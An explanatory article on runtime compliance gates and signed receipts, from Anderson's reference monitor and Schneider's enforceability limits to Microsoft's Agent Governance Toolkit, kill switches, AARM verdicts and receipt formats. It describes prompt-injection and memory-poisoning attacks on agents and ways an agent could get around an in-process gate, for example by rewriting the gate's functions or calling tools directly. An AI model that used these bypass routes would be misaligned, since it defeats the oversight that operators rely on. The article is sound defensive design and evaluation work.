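# Runtime compliance gates and signed output receipts in computing hardware and software

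## What compliance gates and signed receipts are

A compliance gate is a check built into software or a chip that stops a computation, or withholds its result, unless the computation satisfies a stated rule. The machine-readable form of that rule is called the policy. A signed receipt is a record of what a gate decided, or of what a machine ran and produced, in a form that an outsider can verify. Gates and receipts are often used together, but either can be used alone. Many firewalls are gates that issue no receipts, and a signed log can document a computation that no gate could have stopped.

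*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works through the example of an AI assistant that makes payments for its user under policies that include a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. Suppose the cap is $1,000, and the assistant has already sent a supplier $700 that day and now proposes to send $400 more. The gate intercepts the request before it reaches the bank, adds the $400 to the day's total, and refuses because the result, $1,100, exceeds the cap. It would have allowed a request for $200 and raised its running total to $900. In either case, a gate that issues receipts then writes a short record of the request and the verdict and signs it with a cryptographic key, so that the bank or an auditor can check later that nobody has altered it.

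This small run involves two jobs, working out the verdict and holding the payment back. In the terms of NIST, the US standards institute, a policy decision point evaluates the policies, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision on a request. The two can be on different machines with different owners. A correct verdict can't prevent a forbidden payment if the assistant also has the bank password and can call the bank directly.

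Gates also differ in when they act. Before execution, a gate can inspect the request and perhaps the code, but not what the code will do when it runs. A common design withholds something the computation needs until a check passes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes a manufacturer's server that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device has proved its state. During execution, a gate can check each step or require repeated proof that the machine is still in an acceptable state. The same document includes a watchdog timer that forces a reboot unless it keeps receiving fresh evidence about the machine. At release, a gate inspects the finished result, as a statistics office might check a table for identifiable people before publishing it. A gate at this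 stage has the most information, but the computing resources have already been used and someone may have seen the intermediate values.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging a gate comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. The study's expert panel recommended building on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must always be invoked, with no group of programs exempt. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

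Anderson applied the conditions to the Honeywell 635 mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. More testing would not have helped much because, as Anderson points out, a system's security is still unknown after a team of friendly attackers fails to get in.

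The concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that someone has secured the machine room and the communication lines.

Gates for AI agents have adopted the same design. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a reference monitor that checks an agent's whole run so far against rules about the order of events, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a monitor placed where an agent calls a tool. Such a monitor covers only the actions that pass through it, so if an agent can reach a file or a network without making a monitored call, the design does not meet the requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

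### What a gate can enforce by halting

Suppose a gate meets all three conditions. There are still rules that it cannot enforce. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for gates that watch a program step by step and have a single response, which is to halt the program when its next step would break the rule. Such a gate has a record of the run so far. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. Any rule that it enforces must therefore have three features:

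- The rule judges each run on its own. Write P̂(σ) for "run σ is acceptable". A system complies exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every run σ that it can produce.
- A bad beginning stays bad. If P̂(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The program might stop right after τ, so a gate cannot let τ pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- A bad run shows itself in finite time. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂ is already false for some finite opening stretch of σ.

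Computer scientists call rules with these features safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Access control and the cap on transfers are both examples.

A gate can enforce a ban on sending messages after reading a secret file. Schneider's gate for this rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Any read moves it to the second state, which has no permitted transition for a send, so the program halts if it attempts one. The gate needs only one bit of memory, but "send" is hard to define. A program may have many ways of getting a message out, some of them buried deep in the system, and the definition has to include them all.

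A gate that works by halting the program cannot enforce the rule "every request is eventually answered." However long a request has waited, the answer may still come, so the gate can never find a violation, and halting the program would only ensure that the answer never arrives. Adding a deadline does not necessarily help. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A wait that has run over is a finite, visible failure, so this is a safety property, but a halting gate still cannot enforce it because stopping a program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the gate can enforce it.

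A third rule, "the output does not depend on the secret", fails the requirement that each run can be judged on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave that name to rules about the whole set of runs a system can produce. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two possible runs, Tuesday and Thursday are both free. In one, the user's busy slot on Monday is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, it is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. Either offer is fine on its own, and only comparing the two runs shows that the reason for the busy slot has leaked into the message.

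Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. The rule compares runs, and any run is consistent with itself, so a system that could produce only that one run would comply. Flagging that run would be a false alarm for such a system. The proof holds no matter how the monitor reaches its verdict.

A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. If nothing leaves once the program has read the secret, the messages cannot depend on the secret. However, the gate also blocks every harmless message after that point. Schneider notes that all halting mechanisms that purport to prevent information leaks work by enforcing a stricter rule in this way.

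### What a gate gains by holding actions back

Real gates can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed gates they called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a gate can hold actions in a queue while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

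A halting gate cannot enforce the rule that any run which does anything must eventually write an audit entry, for the same reason that it cannot guarantee answers. An edit automaton can, by holding every action until the audit entry appears. If none ever does, the actions are never released. This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps passing through acceptable points, so the gate keeps getting chances to empty its queue. The method does not work for every rule, such as one requiring a program to eventually close each resource it opens. If the openings overlap, there may never be a moment when everything is closed, so the gate may never be able to empty its queue.

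The more important limit is that some actions cannot be delayed. A gate cannot simulate sending an email and then observe how the program handles the reply. Payments are similar. Ray concludes that if a gate on an AI agent must decide before an irreversible action and leave compliant runs untouched, it can enforce only safety properties. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, but blocking the payment may stop one that would have been confirmed. A gate on the release of a result is less constrained, because a result that is still inside the machine can be held until every condition is met.

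All of this assumes that the gate can recognise a bad step. Checking a cap on transfers takes only arithmetic. But another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, and to enforce it the gate depends on a classifier that will sometimes be wrong. Tightening the classifier's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and nothing in the theory removes that tradeoff.

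### When the gate itself breaks

When a gate breaks or the machine cannot reach it, a fail-closed gate stops the work, while a fail-open gate lets it continue unchecked. Schneider's analysis supports failing closed because removing runs never violates a safety property, which means a stopped program is always in compliance. The drawback is that people who rely on the program can't use it while it is stopped.

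On 12 June 2025, a fault in a policy check caused an outage in Google's cloud. A policy change with blank fields had entered the database behind Service Control, the component that checks policies and quotas, and the data spread around the world within seconds. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the blank fields triggered code without proper error handling and sent the service into a crash loop everywhere. With the policy check down, customers' requests failed. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the companies affected. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down the system for posting notices. Its remedy, as reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a Google customer, was to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check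 malfunctions.

Failing open seems reasonable for a quota check, since the worst outcome is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. But it is a bad choice for a gate that has to withstand an opponent, who can get past it just by crashing it. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the flaw to designers who want to keep a product working so that support costs stay low, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security.

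### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 256 bits long, which anyone can compute with a public function. Changing one character of the data produces a very different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. A receipt can therefore contain the hash of a policy or dataset instead of the policy or dataset itself. This hides the contents only if they are hard to guess, because anyone could uncover a hashed salary, for example, by hashing every plausible salary and looking for a match.

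A digital signature ties a piece of data to a key. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if either the data or the signature changes. To prevent an old approval from being reused, the party requesting a signature can supply a nonce (a number used once) and require it to appear in the signed reply.

Signatures protect single records, but a dishonest record-keeper could still drop an awkward one. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so a deletion or a change breaks every later link. The keeper could recompute all the later links, so somebody else should hold a recent hash. A Merkle tree does a similar job for large collections by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root. Proving that one record belongs to a collection of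 a million takes about twenty hashes, and the verifier doesn't need to see the other records. Many transparency logs, which are append-only records open to inspection, use Merkle trees. The operator publishes signed roots, and outsiders compare them to detect any changes to earlier records.

### Enclaves, attestation and computing on hidden data

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor typically encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. This is meant to keep the data hidden even if the operating system is compromised. How well it works depends on the chip. The UN (2023) warns in a handbook on computing with private data that whoever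 runs a computation may still infer hidden values from side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use.

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code it is running. Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the attester and its statement evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values for known good software, and a relying party, such as the server with the model key, acts on the result. The evidence builds up as the machine starts, with each layer of code measuring the next. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, usually by hashing it, before running it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. The verifier normally relies on an endorsement of the bottom layer, typically from the manufacturer.

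Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol by which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It needs no special chip. Many versions split each input into random-looking pieces and calculate on the pieces. In an example from the UN's handbook, retailers want a statistics office to compute a price index but do not want competitors to see their prices. If a party drops out or cheats, the protocol may abort, halting before everyone has the output. MPC protects inputs during the computation, but the result can still reveal them. When two retailers compute an average price, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own price. The handbook treats input privacy and output privacy as separate goals, and a joint computation may also need a gate on its result.

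A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The payment assistant's operator could prove to an auditor that the day's transfers to a supplier totaled less than $1,000 without disclosing any individual amount. To link the proof to the real transfers, the auditor would also need a commitment to them, such as a signed fingerprint from the bank.

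### Four claims that a receipt may support

Suppose the assistant's $200 transfer went through and an auditor has the receipt. The signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record, but not that the signer was honest or that the key hadn't been stolen.

An operator can also sign a claim about which code ran, but the auditor must then trust the operator. Attestation gives better evidence because the statement comes from the hardware, which identifies the code by its hash. The auditor must still read the code to find bugs, and a measurement taken at start-up will not reveal that an attacker took over the program later.

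The auditor may also want to know which policy the gate applied. A receipt can include the policy's hash, but any signer can include the hash of a strict policy and apply a lax one. The claim becomes credible when attestation also covers the gate and the attested code loads the policy, hashes it and applies it in a way that can't be bypassed. The auditor still needs the text of the policy, because the hash doesn't show what the policy permits.

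The hardest claim to support is that the output is correct. A signature is no evidence of this, and attestation is evidence only to the extent that the code and the chip can be trusted. Rerunning the computation provides stronger evidence, as does a cryptographic proof that the output follows from the program and its inputs. Even then, the inputs may be false. If the assistant had sent the supplier another $300 through an account that the gate does not cover, the receipt's total of $900 would be the correct sum of an incomplete list, and the true total of $1,200 would be over the cap. No receipt for the $200 transfer can rule that out, so the auditor needs separate evidence that every payment passes through the gate.

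## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: checking an AI agent's actions before they run

The payment assistant is an example of an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent's tools are the functions and services it can call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of software packages released on 2 April 2026, puts a gate between the model's choice and the tool. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages. The most important here are a policy engine and a runtime with privilege levels and a kill switch.

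### One request, from model to tool

Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's records, reads a web page that contains planted instructions, and decides to delete the production database. The model can't do this by itself. It produces a structured request with the name of a tool (the database), an operation (execute) and the text of the command. Normally the agent framework, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, would send this request straight to the database. The toolkit attaches itself to the framework's extension points, so its policy engine gets the request first and compares it with the rules. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives a rule for this case, which in plain form is:

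```
Rule:      block_drop_database
If:        the tool is "database"
           the operation is "execute"
           the command contains "DROP DATABASE"
Decision:  deny
Priority:  1000
```

The priority settles conflicts when several rules match. Here the request matches, so the gate never calls the database. It returns an error to the agent and logs the attempt. If the policy had allowed the request, the database would have run the command and the result would have gone back to the model. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the toolkit can also check that result for planted instructions before the model reads it.

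Because this rule matches text, it would miss a command that deleted every row of every table, which would do much the same damage. Rules can be broader. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) shows a policy that requires two human approvals within 30 minutes for any action whose name begins with "delete_". But Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name will escape that rule. The toolkit also has a classifier that is meant to recognise destructive requests however the agent words them. It may help, but it brings back the tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

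A gate also has to handle requests that no rule covers. The toolkit denies requests if the policy engine hits an error. But Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows everything, while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any request unless a rule allows it, and is working on a start-up warning.

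### Execution rings and the kill switch

Processors run the core of an operating system at a higher privilege level than ordinary programs. The toolkit copies this idea with four execution rings, and an agent's trust score determines its ring. In April, mosiddi set the threshold for Ring 0, the most privileged, at 900 points out of 1,000. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification from May, instead requires a human engineer to vouch for each Ring 0 operation, whatever the agent's score. Under the draft, Ring 1 requires consensus and a score above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ring 2 requires a score above 0.60. All other agents are in Ring 3.

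The draft also assigns each action to a ring. Administrative actions need Ring 0, irreversible changes need Ring 1, reversible changes need Ring 2, and reading needs only Ring 3. An agent with a score of 0.80 therefore can't delete a database irreversibly, even if nobody has written a rule about databases. This is a useful safeguard, but somebody has to label the deletion as irreversible. The ring system also treats reading as the least dangerous action, although many leaks start with a permitted read. And a trusted agent that has just read a planted instruction still has its earlier score.

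The kill switch is for agents that are already misbehaving. An operator can trigger it by hand, or the software can trigger it after repeated rate-limit violations or an attempt to act above the agent's ring. Under the draft specification, the switch calls a termination routine supplied by the developer and waits five seconds by default. If the developer supplied no routine, or the routine crashes or times out, the switch records that it did not terminate the agent, then removes the agent from its register anyway. Microsoft's tutorial *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* supplies no routine in its opening example, yet describes the agent as terminated.

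Under the default rate limits, a Ring 2 agent can make 40 calls in a burst and 20 more each second, so it could make about 140 calls before the five-second timeout if nothing else stopped it. The switch can roll back unfinished multi-step jobs, but only where an undo exists. According to the draft, the reference software does not enforce quarantine, a milder measure, at runtime. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system, working at the scale of the whole company, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

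### What the published numbers measure

Microsoft's published median timings are 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate one rule, 0.029 for 100 rules and 0.091 for "kernel enforcement", which adds logging and other bookkeeping. The kernel here is part of the toolkit, not the operating system. The developers time each operation thousands of times inside a single program on a workstation, so the figures exclude the network, the language model and any wait for human approval. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects each interaction to take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly because of signature checks and network delay. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* gives 0.268 milliseconds for a "full governance pipeline", about three times the kernel figure.

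I don't think any of these differences matter much for a typical agent, because a call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Human approval adds much more delay.

Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, against an agent whose only protection was written safety instructions, and reports a policy-violation rate of 26.67%. This rate appears to cover only the adversarial prompts, since Microsoft describes it as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which fits 12 out of 45. The project's introductory page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, compares this to a rate of 0.00% with enforcement.

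The first number is decent evidence that written instructions aren't a security boundary, though it comes from a small internal test. The zero is less informative. If a violation means a call that the policy forbids, a working gate that checks every call against that policy will almost necessarily score zero. A gate that refused every request would also score 0.00%, so the figure should be reported with the number of legitimate requests refused. It also doesn't cover harmful actions that the policy permits, or attacks that bypass the gate.

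In its April announcement, Microsoft claims that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, including goal hijacking. But Microsoft also states that the toolkit does not detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* calls its mapping of the toolkit to the OWASP risks an internal self-assessment, not an audit.

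### Five verdicts instead of a halt

Schneider's halting gate ends the whole program. Errico's AARM, an open specification for gates on agents, has five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, step up and defer. A "deny" blocks only one action, so the agent can continue with the rest of its job, but a hijacked agent can also try again.

"Modify" changes the action before running it, as an edit automaton might. For example, a gate could narrow a deletion to records that the user owns. The agent should then be told what actually happened, or it will base its next steps on wrong information about the database.

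The "step up" verdict sends the request to a person. Errico acknowledges that this review is weak because agents can make hundreds of calls a minute, tired reviewers start approving without reading, and attackers have forged what an approval dialog shows. It seems best to save this verdict for rare and serious actions.

"Defer" suspends an action until the gate has more information. Errico's example is an agent that starts to change credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The change may be legitimate, but the session so far doesn't contain enough information to decide. Like the queue in an edit automaton, deferral works only when the action can wait. If nobody resolves the deferral, the action is effectively denied.

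AARM requires the gate to choose among these verdicts using a history of the session, including the user's original request and the sensitivity of the data read so far. One of Errico's rules blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read personal data, which applies Schneider's ban on sending after reading to an AI agent. AARM also allows the gate to measure how far an action has drifted from the user's request, but this is much less precise than a read-then-send rule and has the same problems as classifiers. Errico aimed to specify requirements rather than build a system, so there are no test results for the five verdicts as a set.

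Microsoft has since added its own Agent Control Specification to the toolkit, with the verdicts allow, warn, deny and escalate. The specification allows checks at eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. The policy can use only the snapshot of the session that the surrounding program passes to it, so if that program leaves out an earlier read of a confidential file, a rule that depends on the read won't be triggered.

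### What each layer adds

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much each layer of such a gate contributes. The researchers ran 2,000 synthetic requests through six configurations of their own prototype, not Microsoft's toolkit. Of these requests, 1,093 were attacks from eight families, 555 were legitimate requests that the gate should permit, and the rest were harmless in intent but outside the requester's permissions.

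The baseline was role-based access control, in which each role has a list of permitted tools. The second configuration added tenant binding, which confines a request to the data of the customer organisation it came from. The third added a policy engine with a rule about delegated requests and a threshold on a risk score. The last three configurations added a check of the requester's signed credential, a check of an attestation report from the machine that would run the action, or both.

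| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 1,093) | Legitimate requests refused (of 555) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| With tenant binding | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| With policy engine | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| With credential check, attestation check or both | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

Most of the improvement over the baseline came from tenant binding, which an ordinary access list can provide. The policy engine then stopped 25 more attacks and refused 26 legitimate requests. Over ten versions of the test set, it improved on tenant binding by an average of 2.3 percentage points and refused about 4% of legitimate requests.

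The credential and attestation checks caught only eight more attacks, but these had passed every other rule because their roles and permissions looked legitimate. In the main test, each of the eight had both a bad credential and altered software, so either check alone would have caught it. When Ali and colleagues separated the two faults across ten test sets, the credential check caught 61 of 92 such attacks, the attestation check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

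About a quarter of the attacks got through every configuration. The gate did worst against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the agent's stored memory; 84 of 145 attempts succeeded. The remaining attacks were all requests for a permitted tool and permitted data within the right organisation, so the risk score was almost the only basis for blocking them. Lowering the risk threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks but refused 77 more legitimate requests. At a threshold of 25, the gate blocked nearly every attack but also refused 90% of legitimate requests.

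I would not read these percentages as real-world success rates, because Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the policy, and one part of the risk score was random. They also state that their isolation layer is a stand-in for a real enclave. It hashes the request inside the same program without isolating memory, and software produces the attestation report with a shared key. The experiment therefore tests whether the gate checks a report correctly, not how well an enclave would contain an agent.

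Ali and colleagues also tested a simpler gate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that measures whether planted text can hijack agents doing office tasks. The gate required that anything the agent sends go to a destination that the user named or that is in the organisation's directory, and that risky actions such as deletion match a word in the user's request. It blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals (88.9%) and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. That is a good result for two rules, but the test replayed prepared tool calls instead of running a live model, and a live agent might respond to a refusal by finding another way. Replay could not score another 361 cases.

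### Whether the agent can go around the gate

Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor include that it be tamper-proof and always invoked. The toolkit runs in the same process as the agent, with no separate proxy, which *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) presents as an advantage. This design makes the toolkit fast and easy to install. It is also a weakness if the agent can write and run code in that process, because the code could replace the gate's functions or call the database directly. An agent that can only pick from a fixed list of tools is much less able to do this.

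mosiddi describes an alternative in which the gate runs in a separate container beside the agent. This protects the gate's memory, but the agent must still have no other route to the database. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-level middleware and recommends containers, network rules and access controls beneath it to catch attempts to escape.

Credentials are probably the most important part of this. In Ali and colleagues' proposed design, the agent holds no tool credentials. The gateway attaches them only after approving a request, so a deletion command sent straight to the database would fail at login. Microsoft's toolkit does not track which passwords and tokens an agent holds, so an agent given an email token for one task may still have it during the next, when an attacker could use it. The developers suggest using short-lived credentials from a separate secrets manager,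 and are working on revoking credentials automatically between tasks.

### When the facts change after the check

A verdict can be correct when the gate gives it but wrong by the time the action runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose two people approve the deletion of a customer record because it looks like a duplicate, and the customer places an order under that record ten minutes later. If the agent then deletes the record, it is acting on a genuine approval that is now out of date.

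The toolkit checks each action when the agent invokes it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to subscribe to a market data feed. If the feed later goes stale, the gate doesn't detect this, because it approved the subscription and does not inspect the messages. Temporary privileges also need checking after they are granted. Under the draft specification, an agent's promotion to a higher ring lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most, but the software must run a periodic check to remove expired promotions.

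An old approval can also be reused. The prototype by Ali and colleagues rejects a credential copied to a different request but accepts an exact resubmission of the original request. To prevent this, they suggest keeping a record of used nonces or using short-lived credentials, but they tested neither. For the deletion, it would be better to tie the approval to the exact record and its current version, and have the database confirm that version in the same transaction as the deletion. The gate can't do this without support from the database.

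### Harms that no rule describes

An agent can cause harm through permitted actions alone. If the policy allows an agent to read the customer database and to post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. Microsoft gives this example and says that the toolkit does not recognise when individually allowed actions form a harmful sequence. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that retrieves 200 records through separate authorised queries, assembling a bulk export that no user is allowed to make. In another example, five agents each keep to a limit of one message per customer per day, but one customer gets five messages in a day.

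The developers are working on policies that cover whole workflows. Siddique describes limits on the combined activity of several agents, so that if three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, the total of 105 exceeds a shared limit of 100 and triggers throttling. This would handle the five messages if someone had set it to count messages per customer. Siddique also describes a system in which agents declare their planned actions in advance and the gate checks each action against the plan. One setting, the soft block, lets an unplanned action proceed but lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. That may be fine for an unusual search, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a database.

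Other harms are in the content of an action. In the AgentDojo test, the gate let an agent send a phishing link to a real colleague because the recipient was in the directory and neither rule checked the message. For cases like this, Microsoft says that the toolkit governs what agents do, not what they think or say, and that users should combine it with filters on the model's inputs and outputs. If a harmful action gets past both the gate and the filters, investigators may have to find it in the logs, which record what the agent attempted and what the gate decided, but not whether the action succeeded in the outside world. An outsider would also need signed receipts and some proof that none is missing.

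## Signed decision receipts: records that outsiders can verify

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format for recording a gate's verdict so that an outsider can check the record without contacting the gate's operator. Farley says Microsoft's toolkit can already read and validate such receipts but does not sign them. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's status page lists the June version as an individual submission outside all of the IETF's publication streams, so it is not a standard. The August version expires on 2 March 2027.

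### One refused deletion

In Farley's main example, an agent asks for a tool that deletes a database, and the gate refuses. The receipt consists of a payload, which holds the facts, and a signature. These are the main fields, with an optional link to the previous receipt added:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tool_name | delete_database | The tool that the agent asked for |
| decision | deny | The gate's verdict |
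| reason | tier_insufficient | The agent's trust level was too low |
| policy_digest | sha256:a8f3...c91e | A hash that identifies the policy |
| issued_at | 2026-03-22, 14:32:04 UTC | When the gate issued the receipt |
| previousReceiptHash | sha256:6699... | A hash of the receipt before this one |
| signature | 128 hexadecimal characters | An Ed25519 signature over the payload |

Ed25519 is a common signature scheme with short, 64-byte signatures. To protect privacy, Farley bars raw prompts and tool arguments from receipts, so the payload leaves out the command.

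To compute the policy digest, the operator hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names with their hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. Joining the files before hashing would be ambiguous, since files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc". Outsiders need the files to recompute the digest, so the operator publishes them at a web address that contains it. An auditor should also check which policy was in force when the decision was made, because a digest can match a genuine policy that the operator had already replaced.

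Each receipt links to the previous one through a hash of that whole receipt, including its signature. If the operator re-signs an old payload with a new key, that receipt's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next receipt.

### How a verifier checks the receipt

A signature covers exact bytes, but JSON, the text format of these receipts, allows many ways of writing the same data. One program may put the verdict first, while another may put the tool first or add spaces. A signature made for one version fails on the others, so the signer and the verifier both convert the payload to a canonical form, a single agreed layout with sorted field names and no optional spaces.

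The verifier's steps are:

1. Work out which of the draft's two layouts the receipt uses, and separate the signature from the signed content.
2. Put that content in canonical form and convert it to bytes.
3. Look up the signer's public key from a source other than the receipt.
4. Check the signature over those bytes, using the algorithm that the receipt names.
5. Reject the receipt if the check fails.

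The verifier can also check the chain and the policy by hashing the previous receipt and the published policy files, then comparing the results with the hashes in the payload.

If someone without the signing key changes "deny" to "allow" in a receipt, the canonical bytes change and the signature fails. The next receipt's link also fails because it contains a hash of the original. The operator, who has the key, could re-sign the altered payload and every later receipt, but anyone who had kept an original could expose the change.

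Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A forger can write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. The signature will verify, which Farley considers worse than no signature because it gives false assurance. The draft has told verifiers to reject such keys since June, after a public test exposed the gap. An earlier version also described the bytes to sign in two conflicting ways, so two careful programmers could have written software that rejected each other's valid receipts.

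### False records and missing ones

A valid signature doesn't make the payload true, because an operator can sign "deny" for a deletion that went ahead. Even an accurate "allow" shows only that the gate permitted the action. The tool may have failed or never run, so Farley's format needs a separate receipt, issued after execution, to record what happened.

One way to guard against a lying operator is for the receipt to include evidence signed by someone else. For example, it might include a fund administrator's signed statement that the agent has the right to use certain data. The administrator's name alone proves nothing, because the gate's operator writes the whole payload. The verifier has to get the administrator's key independently, confirm that the operator does not control it, and check the signature. Because the statement isn't tied to this particular decision, the operator could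 still attach a genuine but outdated one to a new receipt, so the verifier also has to check its date and subject. Other designs have hardware sign the record, or require several parties to sign an output jointly, so that the operator's word is not the only evidence.

A person's approval can also serve as independent evidence. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, ties a named approver to one exact action, such as a wire transfer of $2.4 million. The approver uses a key on their own device to sign a hash of the transfer's details together with a nonce. The operator can't forge this signature, and the nonce stops anyone from using the approval twice. But the operator might show the approver one transfer and ask for a signature on another. Schrock calls this the most serious risk in the protocol and requires the most valuable transfers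 to be shown on a second display that the operator does not control.

Omission is harder to detect, because the receipts for other actions don't show that one is missing. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) address this by giving one component, the effector, the only credentials that can make lasting changes. Before each change, the effector must send an event to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If no other component can make changes and nobody has compromised the recorder's key, every change has a record that predates it. Ali and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in which the gateway holds the tool credentials, but Rhodes and Kang also require a record before each change.

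They then bound the chance that a record passes every check although the run broke one of their guarantees, such as the guarantee that no action happens without permission. Assuming sound signatures and hashes, and a gate and recorder that nobody has compromised, the bound is roughly:

P(valid record, broken guarantee) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + a negligible amount

Here ε₁ is the probability that a change goes unrecorded, ε₂ the probability that the run used an undeclared input, and ε₃ the probability that the recorder's clock ran backwards. A leaked database password raises ε₁. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate any of these probabilities, so the formula lists the failures an operator has to prevent but is not evidence that operators prevent them.

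The prototype, running on one machine, added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. A single tool call took 65.9% longer, rising from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but a batch of 50 parallel calls took only 4.4% longer.

Rhodes and Kang also tested altered records and unapproved writes, with 10,000 trials of each, and the validator rejected all of them. These results are weak evidence about whether it would catch writes missing from the record. The validator reads the record, so it can reject a write that appears there without a valid approval, but a write made with a stolen password would not appear there.

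### Cut chains and double histories

The links between receipts reveal when one is removed from the middle of a set, but not when the latest ones are left out. If a gate has issued 100 receipts, removing receipt 50 breaks the link in receipt 51. But if the last three show permitted actions that the operator now regrets, the operator can give an auditor only the first 97, and every signature and link in that set will be valid. Farley warns that people easily mistake the protection the links provide for proof that the set is complete.

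To make truncation detectable, the issuer can regularly sign a statement of how many receipts exist and what the latest hash is. An auditor who holds a statement for 100 receipts will notice if the issuer presents only 97. The statement must be stored where the issuer can't alter it, or the issuer could delete it along with the receipts. Receipts issued since the last statement remain unprotected, so the issuer should publish statements often if the gate controls serious actions.

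An operator could also keep two chains, one recording that the gate refused the deletion and one recording that the gate allowed it, and show the first to a regulator and the second to a customer. Security engineers call this equivocation. Each chain passes every check on its own, so the regulator and the customer can detect the equivocation only by comparing their chains.

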